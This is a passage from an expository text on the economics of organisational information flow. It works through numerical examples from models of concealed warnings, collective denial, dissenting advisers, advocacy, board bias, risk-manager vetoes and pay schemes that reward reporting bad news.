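Their model has no leader, but a leader whose bonus depends on her staff's effort has the same motive to keep a warning from them. The motive weakens as the news gets worse. In the example, the colleague would show his proof if the flawed design produced less than about 1.63, because extra effort on a very bad design is worth little.

### Shared denial

Severe news has a different effect in Bénabou's model, where people persuade themselves it is not true. They care about both the eventual result and how they feel while they wait for it. When bad news arrives, they each either accept it or put it out of their minds.

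Suppose everyone on a project receives conclusive evidence that the product is harmful. Continuing to work costs each person 1. Half of his eventual payoff depends on his own choice and half on his colleagues' choices. If everyone continues, each gains 10 from a safe product and loses 30 from a harmful one. Each person cares as much about the hope or dread he feels while waiting as about the result itself.

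If his colleagues accept the news and stop, he accepts it too, because he can then stop and get 0. Denial would give him hope worth 10, but he would lose 15 through his own work and another 1 in effort, for a total of −6.

If his colleagues are in denial, he will lose 15 because of them whatever he does. If he accepts the news, he both dreads and suffers that loss, for a total of −30. If he joins them in denial, he loses 30 in the end and spends 1 on effort, but meanwhile he believes the product is probably safe. He knows he tends to ignore bad news, so his confidence only returns to the prior of 0.9, which makes his prospects worth 6. His total is −25, so he prefers denial. The same people with the same evidence can therefore settle into either realism or denial.

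Bénabou shows that both cultures are possible when

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L),

where q is the probability of good news, H and L are the project's values after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the share of a person's payoff that depends on others. Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 15. With an ordinary warning from the reviewer's test, which leaves a 69% chance that the product is safe, the condition fails even if a person's payoff depends entirely on others. The news has to be bad enough, and the members' fates sufficiently tied together, for other people's denial to make the truth unbearable.

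Leaders have a large influence in this model because their decisions usually affect subordinates' prospects more than the reverse. If the reviewer could lose his job because the leader refuses to face the facts, he has more to dread and so more reason to share her optimism. Bénabou cites evidence that some people in failing businesses really are deluded. Mid-level managers in mortgage securitization were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts covering other industries.

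Optimism can be useful when continued effort still helps the group after bad news, as in a team sport. When continued effort does harm, Bénabou finds that denial makes people worse off on average, partly because they can never fully trust good news. They would gain by protecting dissenters in advance, even though they might all refuse to listen to them once bad news arrived.

### Managers who fear their subordinates

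In a large company, the reviewer usually reports through a middle manager, who may fear what else the reviewer could tell the leader. In Friebel and Raith's model, managers recruit and train their own subordinates, and an able subordinate may try to convince the leader that he would do the manager's job better.

Suppose an incompetent manager's unit succeeds 50% of the time with an able reviewer and 30% of the time with a weak one. The manager keeps the job if the unit succeeds and the leader does not learn that the reviewer is more competent than the manager. If the reviewer cannot reach the leader, the manager has a 50% chance of staying with an able reviewer, and so prefers one. If an able reviewer's message would reach the leader 40% of the time, that chance falls to 30%, the same as with a weak reviewer. If messages get through more often than that, the manager is safer with a weak reviewer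 and may deliberately recruit badly or neglect training.

A rule against going over a manager's head can thus give the company better reviewers, though it hears less from them. Friebel and Raith show that complete openness can still be best if the leader has some control over the manager's hiring, if future output matters more than present output, or if openness brings other benefits, such as early warning of a dangerous product. They also consider severance pay for managers whom the leader replaces despite good results, which makes an able subordinate less threatening to the manager.

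They expect more restrictions where subordinates can take their manager's job and where managers earn much more than they could elsewhere. Their evidence comes mostly from management writers, who warn that bypassed managers become resentful and may retaliate. They also cite a 1997 survey in which only 9% of 305 firms let subordinates formally appraise their superiors, though firms might avoid such appraisals for other reasons.

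### Inheriting a reported problem

A subordinate who expects promotion has a further reason to stay silent. In *Organizational Concealment* (Tajika 2017), each worker spends one period as a subordinate and the next as a manager. If a subordinate reports a problem and his manager ignores it, the subordinate inherits an officially known problem when he becomes manager. He would then get more blame for an accident than if the problem had not been known.

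Suppose a defect has a 20% chance of causing an accident each year. The reviewer will be the manager next year, and he expects every manager, including himself, to find the defect too costly to fix. If he says nothing and an accident happens this year, he loses 2. If one happens next year, he loses 5 if the defect was on record and 1 if it was not. Reporting the defect now reduces his expected loss this year by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But there is an 80% chance of no accident this year, and he would then face a 20% chance of losing an extra 4 next year. Reporting therefore adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.64 to his expected loss next year, which is more than the 0.4 reduction this year, so he keeps quiet.

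This assumes that his own subordinate will keep quiet too. If there is an 80% chance that the next reviewer will find and report the defect, it will probably go on record anyway. His own report then adds only a fifth of 0.64, or about 0.13, so he makes it. As in Bénabou's model, the same firm can have either of two cultures, but here people know the truth and expect their successors to behave as they do.

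Tajika finds that problems that grow quickly are more likely to stay hidden, because the blame a worker risks later as a manager is then larger than the blame he avoids now. Punishing managers more heavily for ignoring known problems encourages them to act on reports but can discourage subordinates from making them. Rewards for solving problems can also discourage reports, since a subordinate may hide a problem until he is the manager and can collect the reward. A reviewer who will never hold the manager's job has none of these motives, and in Friebel and Raith's model he is also less of a threat to the manager.

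### Several managers in a row

Mahzoon (2022) studies longer reporting chains in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*. Only the first person sees the evidence, and each of the others can withhold or blur what he receives but cannot add to it. Everyone commits in advance to a rule for what he will pass on, and those further along the chain know the rule.

Suppose a conclusive test shows that 100 of 1,000 products are harmful. The leader holds a product if she thinks the probability of harm is at least 0.25. Two managers stand between her and the reviewer. A nervous manager wants to hold every product, while a demanding manager wants to hold only those whose probability of harm is at least 0.9.

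If the nervous manager reports to the leader, she will issue the same warning for the 100 harmful products and 300 safe ones, because a 0.25 probability of harm is just enough to make the leader hold all 400. The demanding manager foresees this and passes nothing on, so the leader launches all 1,000 products. If the demanding manager reports to the leader instead, the nervous manager can include at most 11 safe products in the warning, because he would block it if she added more. The leader then holds 111 products, including all the harmful ones.

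Mahzoon concludes that a chief executive should choose her vice president, the last link in the chain, very carefully. In this example, she does best with someone harder to convince than she is. A vice president with the same threshold as hers would pass on the diluted warning, and she would gain nothing by acting on it. But a vice president who wanted every product launched would block all warnings.

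The advice depends on managers keeping to their announced rules. Mahzoon contrasts the model with work by Ambrus and colleagues on cheap talk through a chain. They found that, when nobody randomizes, the order of intermediaries does not matter and adding intermediaries cannot improve the leader's information.

### Why agreement persists

*Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) combines the models of Crawford and Sobel and of Prendergast with ideas from the study of cultural evolution. McEntire argues that comforting falsehoods spread through organisations because they are simple, because high-status people hold them, and because everyone else seems to believe them. The synthesis is informal, and McEntire describes its central formula as a heuristic.

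McEntire's argument goes beyond the models it cites in several places. McEntire's subordinates fear that a superior will doubt their competence or audit their reasoning, whereas Prendergast's worker earns more by coming close to the manager's estimate. McEntire also says that subordinates systematically deceive executives, but the superior in Crawford and Sobel's model is poorly informed, not fooled. Neither model explains how beliefs spread, so that part of McEntire's argument may be right but needs separate evidence.

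In *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, Galindo-Silva (2026) models why conformity persists. People who practise independent judgement question procedures that still seem to work, and their colleagues cannot tell whether a question comes from diligence or hostility. If hostile staff ask two questions a year about the company's tests and conscientious staff ask 18, any given question has a 10% chance of being hostile and raises little suspicion. If conscientious staff ask only two, the chance is 50%. Colleagues then become less willing to cooperate with anyone who asks questions, so even fewer people ask them.

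After long enough in such a trap, few people still have independent judgement. Protecting dissent lets those few use theirs immediately, but it cannot quickly restore the judgement of the rest, because people change their habits only from time to time. It may even do harm at first if the people who depart from the routine are not competent enough. Galindo-Silva finds that a company with very little independent judgement left cannot recover without more direct help in rebuilding it. A company with somewhat more may or may not recover, depending on whether its staff expect it to. Temporary support therefore has to last until questioning becomes common, and staff turnover limits how soon that can happen.

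## When does appointing dissenters improve decisions?

Rather than wait for its staff to develop independent judgement, a company can appoint people whose different preferences or beliefs make them likely to disagree with the leader, even if they are no wiser than she is. How much this helps depends on whether they carry out her decisions, advise her or have the power to stop her.

### A leader who needs someone's effort

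*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) models a decision maker who chooses between two projects and an implementer who carries out her choice. Each project is initially equally likely to be the right one, and the decision maker has evidence about which it is. A project succeeds only if it is the right one and the implementer works hard on it. Both people have a favourite project. The implementer cannot refuse an order, but he can carry it out without enthusiasm, which Landier and colleagues call "passive resistance".

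Suppose the leader must choose between a quick launch and a slow rebuild, and an engineer will do the work. A successful launch is worth 4 to her and a successful rebuild 1. The engineer gains 1 if his favourite project succeeds and 0.5 if the other does. Working hard reduces his payoff by an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and he learns the amount after she gives the order. He works hard if his expected gain is above that amount, so the probability that he works hard equals his expected gain.

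Now evidence that is right 70% of the time favours the rebuild, and both of them see it.

| Engineer's favourite | Her order | Chance the order is right | Chance he works hard | Chance of success | Expected value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launch | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Launch | Rebuild | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Rebuild | Launch | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Rebuild | Rebuild | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

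With an engineer who shares her preference, she orders the launch and ignores the evidence. With one who prefers the rebuild, she follows it.

In general, if the evidence for the rebuild has accuracy a, she follows it when

a² × (his gain from the rebuild) ≥ 4(1 − a)² × (his gain from the launch).

Accuracy is squared because it affects both the chance that the project is right and the engineer's willingness to work on it. She follows contrary evidence once its accuracy reaches 0.59 with a dissenting engineer, or 0.74 with a like-minded one. If the project needed nobody's effort, the threshold would be 0.80.

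The dissenting engineer is also biased. If he chose the project himself, he would ignore evidence for the launch unless it was at least 67% accurate. With evidence that is 60% accurate, each of them would stick to a favourite when deciding alone. When she gives the orders and he does the work, she follows the evidence, whichever project it favours. Only a much more partisan engineer would change this. With 70% accurate evidence, he would have to value the rebuild about 22 times as much as the launch before she ordered the rebuild regardless of the evidence.

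In Landier and colleagues' own model, only the leader sees the evidence, so the implementer, here the engineer, has to guess whether an order reflects the evidence or her taste. If he assumes that every order reflects the evidence, she can order the launch against the evidence without losing any of his effort. The accuracy the evidence needs before she will follow it then rises to 0.67 with a dissenter and 0.89 with a like-minded engineer.

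Dissent also makes her orders more credible. Suppose her private evidence is 80% accurate. With a like-minded engineer, she always orders the launch. He learns nothing from the order and works hard half the time, so 25% of projects succeed. With a dissenter, she follows the evidence and he knows it, and 48% succeed.

### The cost in motivation

A dissenter works less hard on the leader's favourite project. If the evidence is too weak to change the leader's mind, the company loses some of the dissenter's effort without getting better decisions. The table covers the earlier case, in which both of them see the evidence.

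| Accuracy of the evidence | Success rate with a like-minded engineer | Success rate with a dissenting engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.60 | 26% | 27% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 37% |
| 0.80 | 48% | 48% |

At 0.80 she follows the evidence with either engineer, and each gets his favourite project half the time, so the choice between them makes no difference.

Dissent also reduces success when one project is usually right. Suppose the launch is the right choice 80% of the time and the evidence is 90% accurate. Evidence for the rebuild then makes the rebuild only 69% likely to be right. That is enough to persuade a leader with a dissenting engineer, but not one with a like-minded engineer. The like-minded pair still succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 47% for the other pair, because the dissenter puts so little effort into the launches that should go ahead. Landier and colleagues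 likewise find that when the status quo is very likely to be right, the best organisation has a leader and staff who both favour it. When there is more doubt, they recommend a leader who dislikes the status quo and staff who like it, which is a reason to hire leaders from outside.

They apply the same reasoning to government agencies. A politically neutral agency is useful when ministers have information it lacks, such as whether the public will accept a reform, because ministers must act on that information to get its cooperation. If ministers know no more than the agency, as may be true of an imminent terrorist attack, neutrality loses this benefit, and a loyal agency is better because it works harder.

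In the model, the firm's owner decides how much dissent to have. If the leader did the hiring, she would choose a like-minded engineer however accurate the evidence was. With 70% accurate evidence, for example, her expected payoff is 1.16 with him and 0.74 with the dissenter, although the dissenter raises the success rate from 29% to 37%. In a companion paper, Landier and colleagues therefore treat executives appointed before the chief executive as more independent. They find that companies with more such executives perform better, but note that this could also be because senior executives are more willing to warn the board.

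### Advisers who disagree

A leader can ignore an adviser without damaging the project, so the adviser can influence her only by bringing evidence. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, show that an adviser who disagrees with the leader searches harder for evidence. In their model, the adviser wants the same outcome as the leader but starts with a different belief about the facts, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser's search may produce verifiable evidence or nothing.

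Suppose the leader must match a product's safeguards to its danger. Danger is measured on a scale where its variance is 1, and the reviewer's test has an error variance of 1. The leader and the reviewer both lose the square of any mismatch. She believes such products have an average danger of zero. A like-minded reviewer expects a loss of 1 without a test and 0.5 with one, so he gains 0.5 from testing.

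A reviewer who believes that the average is 1 expects a loss of 2 without a test, because he thinks her starting point is wrong. With a test, he expects a loss of 0.75: 0.5 from remaining uncertainty and 0.25 because she will still choose a level that he thinks is 0.5 too low. His gain from testing is therefore 1.25, two and a half times that of the like-minded reviewer. He works harder because he expects the evidence to move her closer to his view.

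But he does not show her everything. Suppose his search succeeds half the time. In equilibrium he hides any result between about −2.3 and −0.3, because it would reassure her more than he thinks it should. Given her belief about the product, she expects 37% of results to fall in this range. He shows results below −2.3 because they persuade him too that the product is fairly safe. She knows he hides some reassuring results, so she takes his silence as mildly reassuring and sets the safeguards at −0.15 instead of zero. He dislikes that, so he has a further reason to find something he can show her, and his gain from testing rises to almost 1.6.

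If an adviser's effort were fixed, a decision maker would do best with a like-minded adviser, who hides nothing. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses his effort, the decision maker does better with at least some difference of opinion, because a slight difference causes very little withholding compared with the extra work it motivates. They do not show that a large difference is better than a small one.

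A different preference does not have the same effect. Suppose the reviewer shares her beliefs but always wants safeguards 1 higher than she does. If test results are public, his gain from testing is 0.5, the same as a like-minded reviewer's, because he has no reason to expect the result to move her towards what he wants. If results are private, he wants to avoid making her suspicious by staying silent, but a slight bias need not leave her better off.

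The two kinds of disagreement can also offset each other. Suppose a reviewer believes the average danger is 1 but wants safeguards 0.5 lower than she does for any known danger. Once they have seen a test result, they want the same level of safeguards, so he has no reason to hide anything. He still gains 0.75 from testing, 50% more than the like-minded reviewer.

These incentives disappear if the leader lets the reviewer make the decision. The reviewer who expects a danger of 1 would then set the safeguards at 1 if he had no test result, so his gain from testing would fall from 1.25 to 0.5. Che and Kartik call this complacency. Dessein found that delegation usually beats advice, but in his model the subordinate already knows the truth and needs no incentive to look for it.

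In this example, any test result changes the leader's choice of safeguards a little. The case for appointing a dissenter is weaker when she can only launch or hold. If she starts from a 0.02 probability of harm, she launches even after a warning, so a reviewer with a single test of the usual accuracy cannot change her decision and has no more reason to run the test than if he agreed with her.

### Two advocates or one investigator

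A leader who wants to know both the dangers and the benefits of a product may do better to hire two people, one to argue each side, than to have one person look for both. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why in *Advocates*. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) describe and extend Dewatripont and Tirole's model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Suppose a product is in a limited trial. The leader will withdraw it if she sees only evidence of danger and release it widely if she sees only evidence of benefit. If she sees both or neither, she will continue the trial. She can judge the evidence, but nobody could enforce a contract that depended on it, so she has to base pay on her decision. Searching for either kind of evidence costs an investigator K and succeeds 40% of the time.

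If one investigator does both searches, she has to reward him for a change from the trial, because she would continue it if he did nothing. One search leads to a change 40% of the time, and two searches only 48% of the time, because the second may turn up evidence that cancels what the first found. To make the second search worthwhile for him, she must offer a bonus of K/0.08, or 12.5K. He then earns 6K on average for work that costs him 2K. If each search succeeded more than half the time, no payment based on her decision would get him to do both.

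With two advocates, she pays one only if she withdraws the product and the other only if she releases it. Each earns his bonus 24% of the time, when he finds evidence and his opponent does not. A bonus of about 4.2K covers his effort, and the two bonuses together cost her 2K on average. *Partisan Advocates* adds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial people, especially as advocates. This makes sense if someone who already wants an outcome needs less money to look for evidence in its favour.

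An advocate may lose his incentive to search if his opponent finds evidence early. Once there is evidence of danger, the advocate for release can at best get the trial continued, and he earns nothing for that. Beniers and colleagues find that to keep him searching, the leader would also have to pay advocates when the trial continues, which sometimes rewards people who have done nothing. She can avoid this by having the advocates search in turn. After the first has finished, she offers the second 2.5K for whichever decision his evidence would produce, which is to continue the trial if there is evidence of danger and to release the product if there is not. Searching in turn means a slower decision or a shorter search.

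In a choice between two options, another reason the order of the arguments matters is that the leader may not need to hear both sides. Beniers and colleagues point out that a leader who leans towards the status quo should first ask for the case for change, because she needs the case against it only if there is something to rebut. By the same reasoning, a leader who will launch unless she hears otherwise should first ask about the dangers.

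### Like and opposed biases

In Beniers and colleagues' version, advocates cannot hide or forge what they find. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) instead studies cheap talk, in which experts can misreport what they know. A leader consults two biased, perfectly informed experts, who speak one after the other. Krishna and Morgan prove that she never learns everything they know, but that under fairly mild conditions she does better with experts whose biases are opposed than with two who lean the same way. In the earlier example of testing time, a reviewer who wants shorter delays would be most precise about the products on which a cautious reviewer is vague.

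Their leader knows how biased each expert is. *On the Combination of Biased Members* (Shimizu 2023) assumes that she knows only the direction of each bias, which reverses the result. In this model, a product is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and the reviewers know which. The leader sets the level of safeguards between 0 and 1 to match the probability of harm. A cautious reviewer wants a higher level than she does. Only he knows how much higher, and the difference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

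Suppose the product is safe. If both reviewers are cautious, one report of "safe" is enough to convince her, because neither would call a harmful product safe. A false warning therefore changes her decision only if the other reviewer also gives one, and then she raises the safeguards from 0 to 0.70. That increase is too large for a mildly biased reviewer, so a reviewer lies only if his bias is above 0.35. If the other reviewer leans towards launching, he will correctly report that the product is safe. A false warning then produces conflicting reports, and she compromises on safeguards of 0.5, which a cautious reviewer prefers to 0 if his bias is above 0.25.

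| Reviewers | Bias above which a reviewer lies | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.250 |
| One | 0.29 | 0.207 |
| Two with opposed biases | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Two with like biases | 0.35 | 0.148 |

Two reviewers with opposite biases are still better than one, because the second source of information outweighs the extra lying. With enough reviewers who share a bias, Shimizu's leader can get as close to the truth as she likes. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* also finds that a leader prefers experts with equal biases to those with opposite ones, so the case for balancing a cautious adviser with a bold one is weaker than it looks. That case depends on her knowing roughly how much each adviser exaggerates.

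### Boards that dislike saying yes

*Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2022) studies a chief executive who wants to expand the company even at some cost to its shareholders, but needs the board's approval for each project. Everyone knows the value of a routine project, but for a novel one, she designs the test that informs the board. She can decide what counts as a pass, but she cannot hide or falsify the result.

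Suppose a product's value to shareholders is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and the chief executive wants to launch any product worth more than −4. If the pass mark for a novel product is −4, the products that pass are worth 3 on average. A neutral board approves anything with a positive expected value, so it accepts them all, including those that lose money.

A board that insists on an expected value of 2 accepts them all too, since their expected value is 3. It also rejects routine products worth between 0 and 2, so its caution only hurts the shareholders. A board that insists on 5 forces the chief executive to raise the pass mark to 0, because only then are passing products worth 5 on average. This board accepts exactly the novel products that the shareholders want, but it rejects every routine product worth less than 5.

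The best board is therefore either neutral or strongly biased against approval, never mildly biased. In this example, if 20% of products are routine, the shareholders do best with a board that insists on about 4.7. A neutral board is better once more than about 43% are routine. Even the strongly biased board approves a few novel products that lose money, because a board strict enough to stop them all would reject too many good routine ones.

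Gregor and Michaeli also let the board investigate at a cost. The chief executive then designs a test that gives the board no reason to investigate. The threat of an investigation restrains her more when the board is expert, so expert boards should be biased against approval more often, but less strongly.

Many earlier models favoured boards whose interests are close to the chief executive's. Gregor and Michaeli explain that these models assume she already knows the answer and can misreport it freely, so an unfriendly board learns little from her. In their own model, she still has to choose what a test will measure, and a sceptical board is useful because she must choose a test strict enough to convince it.

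### When independent risk managers fail

Risk managers at banks can veto traders' positions. In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar used a model close to that of optimal dissent to ask why this check had failed before the financial crisis. A trader chooses between a risky asset and a safer one, and a public signal indicates which will pay off. She shares in gains but not in losses, so she prefers the risky asset. The risk manager approves her choice if his own expected gain exceeds the cost of the capital it ties up.

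Suppose the signal is 70% accurate and favours the safer asset. The risk manager gains 1 if the chosen asset pays off, whichever it is, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He therefore approves the safer asset 70% of the time and the risky one 30% of the time. The trader's chance of a reward is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with the safer asset and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with the risky one. She follows the signal unless the risky asset would pay her more than 5.4 times as much.

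Steeper bonuses for traders or riskier assets can push the ratio past that limit, even if the risk manager's own pay does not change. If he shares in the upside and gains twice as much from the risky asset, he approves it twice as often and the limit falls to 2.7. An independent risk manager therefore needs pay that does not rise with the traders' profits, but even a risk manager on flat pay cannot restrain a trader who has enough to gain.

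Traders can also offer favours, such as a better-paid job on the trading floor. Suppose the risky asset would pay the trader 5 and the safer one 1, which is just within the limit. If she promises the risk manager a favour worth 0.6 in return for approval, his approval rate for the risky asset rises from 30% to 90%. Her expected payoff from the risky asset, after paying for the favour, is then 0.81, compared with 0.49 from the safer one. When favours are possible, she follows the signal only if the risky asset pays her less than about 3.7 times as much as the safer one. Landier and colleagues mention the French bank Société Générale, where an internal inquiry into a huge fraudulent trading loss in 2008 found that a middle-office employee had colluded with the trader.

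One remedy in the model is to charge more capital for positions that go against the signal. If the risky asset pays the trader 8 times as much, an extra charge of 0.1 on the risk manager's cost is enough to make her choose the safer one again. Landier and colleagues prove that a large enough charge always works when there are no favours. In practice, banks would base the charge on market prices, which may understate risk just when it is building up. The Swiss bank UBS reported that it had passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for how they used it.

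### Effort, speech and veto

The leader in the earlier example values a successful launch at 4 and a successful rebuild at 1, and has seen 70% accurate evidence for the rebuild. If she can launch without the engineer's help, a reviewer who can only speak adds nothing, because she already has the evidence and will launch anyway. He is more useful to a leader who would change her mind if she knew more, because disagreeing with her makes him search harder for evidence.

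A reviewer with a veto can change her decision without telling her anything new. She expects 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from a launch that he approves and 0.7 from a rebuild, so she will propose the rebuild if he is less than 58% as likely to approve a launch as a rebuild. But he must be willing to approve a launch when the evidence supports it. If he blocks every launch, she will propose the rebuild every time, and the company's decisions will reflect his bias instead of hers.

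The reluctant engineer has influence without formal power, and the leader cannot order him to be enthusiastic. He keeps that influence only while he is hard to replace and the project depends on effort she cannot check. A veto holder has influence even when the project needs nothing from him, but he keeps the veto only while someone above the leader protects it.

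## How can an organisation pay for bad news?

The person building a product is often the first to learn that it will fail, but warning the company casts doubt on his own work. He does better to keep quiet and hope if the company pays him only for success, yet he has little reason to work hard if it pays him as much for a warning. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) derive the contract that best balances encouraging early warnings with rewarding effort.

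### Three levels of pay

An engineer is building a product. He can work hard, which costs him 0.5, or coast, which costs him nothing. Partway through, he learns x, the probability that the product will succeed. The leader sees neither his effort nor x. Success earns the company 30 and failure loses it 30, so judged on its own, the product is worth continuing only if x is above 0.5. If he coasts, x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. If he works hard, the chance that x falls below any given level is the square of that level, so high values are more likely and the average is 2/3. He cares only about his average pay, and his pay cannot be negative in any outcome.

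If nobody can stop the product, a bonus for success is enough to make the leader work hard. Hard work raises the chance of success by 1/6, so a bonus of 3 just compensates him for his effort. On average, the company earns 10 and pays him 2, which leaves it with 8.

Suppose she can now stop the product if he warns her that x is below 0.5. Under the old bonus he would never warn her, because he expects 3x if he stays silent and nothing if she stops the product. To get honest warnings, she has to pay him half the success bonus for each one, so that he expects the same from warning her as from staying silent exactly when x is 0.5. But if she pays 3 for success and 1.5 for a warning, he expects 2.125 if he works hard and 1.875 if he coasts. The difference of 0.25 doesn't cover his effort, so he coasts. She has to double both payments, to 6 for success and 3 for a warning, and pay nothing for a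 failure he didn't warn her about. The company's earnings rise to 12.5, but his average pay rises to 4.25, which takes up nine-tenths of the gain from the warnings and leaves the company with 8.25.

The same reasoning gives the pay for any cutoff z below which he should warn her. Since a warning pays z times the success bonus, he earns as much from a stopped product as from one that continues with a probability of success of z. His average pay is therefore the success bonus times the average of whichever is larger, x or z. Call this average H(z) if he works hard and L(z) if he coasts. Then

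success pay = 0.5 / [H(z) − L(z)] and warning pay = z × success pay.

In this example, H(z) = 2/3 + z³/3 and L(z) = 1/2 + z²/2. As z rises towards 1, the two averages converge and the bonus grows without limit.

Levitt and Snyder prove that no other ranking of payments is better for the leader than paying most for success, less for a warning that stops the project, and least for failure without warning. They compare this scheme with honour codes and guilty pleas, which reduce the punishment for people who come forward.

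### Why some warnings cost nothing extra

Stopping the product creates the extra cost, because nobody then finds out whether it would have succeeded. The outcome was the leader's only evidence of the engineer's effort, so she has to pay more for the successes she still observes. Milder interventions, such as adding staff to a struggling project, also make the outcome weaker evidence of his effort.

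She doesn't have to pay extra for a warning if the way she uses it doesn't affect whether the product succeeds. Suppose she can prepare a recall team, which costs 2 and saves 10 if the product fails. On average, the company gains 1.33 if she prepares the team for every product, and 1.71 if she prepares it only when the engineer puts the chance of success below 0.8. She can keep his pay at 3 for success and nothing for failure, and he has no reason to lie because his report affects neither his pay nor the product.

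The leader can also recover some of the evidence by letting a few doubtful products continue. Suppose she stops a random 90% of the products he warns her about and lets the rest run. She pays him nothing for a stopped product and 30 if one of the others succeeds. After a warning he expects 0.1 × 30x = 3x, the same as he would expect from silence, so his original incentive to work is unchanged. The company earns 12.25, pays 2 and nets 10.25. By stopping a larger share and raising the reward to match, she can bring the net arbitrarily close to 10.5. Levitt and Snyder mention this possibility only in a footnote, and it would be reckless if a failed product could injure people. A confined trial would serve the same purpose if it showed how the product would have performed.

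### Why the leader should not act on every warning

If the leader cannot use random trials, her best option is to promise to stop a product only when x is below about 0.36. She then pays 4.26 for success and 1.53 for a warning.

| Arrangement | Success pay | Warning pay | Company's earnings before pay | Average pay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 3 | – | 10 | 2 | 8.00 |
| Stop below 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 12.5 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
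| Stop below 0.36 | 4.26 | 1.53 | 12.0 | 2.9 | 9.12 |
| Flat pay, engineer coasts, stop below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.50 |
| First best | – | – | 12.5 | 0.5 | 12.00 |

Her promise means continuing with some products that she expects to lose money. About 12% of products have an x between 0.36 and 0.5. They lose 4 each on average, which costs the company about 0.5 per product when averaged over all products. But she can reduce the engineer's average pay by 1.3, because stopping fewer products gives her more evidence of his effort. The calculation assumes the company bears the whole loss from a failure. Some of the products she lets through have a 64% chance of failing, and if customers bear part of the harm, the promise saves the company money at their expense.

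The promise is also hard to keep. If the engineer admits that x is 0.45, continuing would lose 3 on average, so she will want to stop. He would then get 1.53 instead of the 1.92 he could have expected if the product had continued, so next time he will claim a higher figure. Levitt and Snyder show that if he is to report x truthfully and she remains free to act on it, the cutoff must be 0.5. The company then nets 8.25 instead of 9.12.

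The leader may even prefer to hear no warnings. If hard work costs the engineer 0.6 instead of 0.5, the company nets 7.4 with warnings and hard work, 7.5 with warnings and flat pay, and 7.6 with hard work and no warnings. A leader who could keep a promise would get 8.55.

One way to keep it is to let the engineer decide when to stop. With pay of 4.26 and 1.53, he stops the product exactly when x is below 0.36, without anyone checking his judgement. This works even if x is only a vague impression that no contract could describe. But the leader must not take the decision back, and the pay must match the stakes, because an engineer who earned only a success bonus would never stop the product.

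In this example, she could get the same result without giving up her authority if he said only "stop" or "go". When he says "go", she infers that x is above 0.36 and averages 0.73, so she is happy to continue. This stops working once she can see how confident he is. Levitt and Snyder suggest that a leader can also benefit from being too busy to interfere, or from having a "skunk works", a team that works off site with its own budget and authority.

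In the launch example, where success gains 10 and failure loses 30, the company should not pay for effort. Even if it stopped every product with an x below 0.75, hard work would bring in only 2.29 before pay, and a contract that induced it would cost at least 2, leaving at most 0.29. With flat pay, the engineer coasts but has no reason to hide bad news, and the company nets 1.25. Prendergast recommended weak incentives to keep workers from echoing their managers. Here, they are worthwhile because a failed launch is so costly that early warning matters more than effort.

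### Reviewers who did not build the product

An outside reviewer has no past work to defend, so he can report bad news on a flat salary. Stopping a product destroys evidence, but his review can replace it. If he learns x, the company can pay the engineer three times the reviewer's estimate of x whether or not the product continues. The engineer then has the same incentive as when nobody could stop the product, and his average pay is 2. The company nets 10.5 before paying the reviewer, so it can pay him up to 1.4 without doing worse than under the best contract that relies on the engineer's own warnings.

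But the reviewer has to understand the product almost as well as the engineer does, and the engineer now has a strong reason to win him over. The reviewer can also lose his independence over time. As Levitt and Snyder point out, an auditor who later finds that he missed a fraud has the same motive to hide it as the person who committed it. The same applies to a reviewer who has cleared an early version of a product and then finds a defect in it. Levitt and Snyder suggest that this may be why companies tend to hire consultants for short periods, though some managers hire consultants just to support what they have already decided.

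Instead of paying for bad news, a company can sometimes give the insider a personal stake in reporting it. Passengers need not worry that a pilot will conceal a fault in the aircraft, because he is on board. Levitt and Snyder suggest having the mechanic fly too if his honesty is in doubt.

### Separating approval from execution

Kishore (2018), in *Why Risk Managers?*, asks why banks rely on risk managers to veto bad investments instead of paying traders and loan officers to choose well. He answers that the pay that makes employees work hard on a project also makes them choose projects that are too risky.

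For example, a product manager might have to choose between a cautious and an ambitious version of a product, and then work to make it succeed. The cautious version earns 10 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3. The ambitious version may be sound or flawed. If it is sound, it earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 30 with probability 0.8. If it is flawed, it earns nothing with probability 0.7, 10 with probability 0.1 and 30 with probability 0.2. Before he chooses, the manager privately learns the probability that the ambitious version is sound, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Neglecting the work is worth 1 to him, but it lowers the probability of earning 30 by 0.2 and raises the probability of earning nothing by the same amount.

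A bonus of 5 for a result of 30 is the cheapest way to make him work. With that bonus, he picks the ambitious version whenever the probability that it is sound exceeds 0.17, because it then has the better chance of earning 30. The company does better with the ambitious version only when that probability exceeds 0.53. To align his choice with the company's interest, the leader would also have to pay him 2 for a result of 10, which adds 0.91 to his average pay. Her best compromise is to pay about half as much for a result of 10 and accept a cutoff of 0.37.

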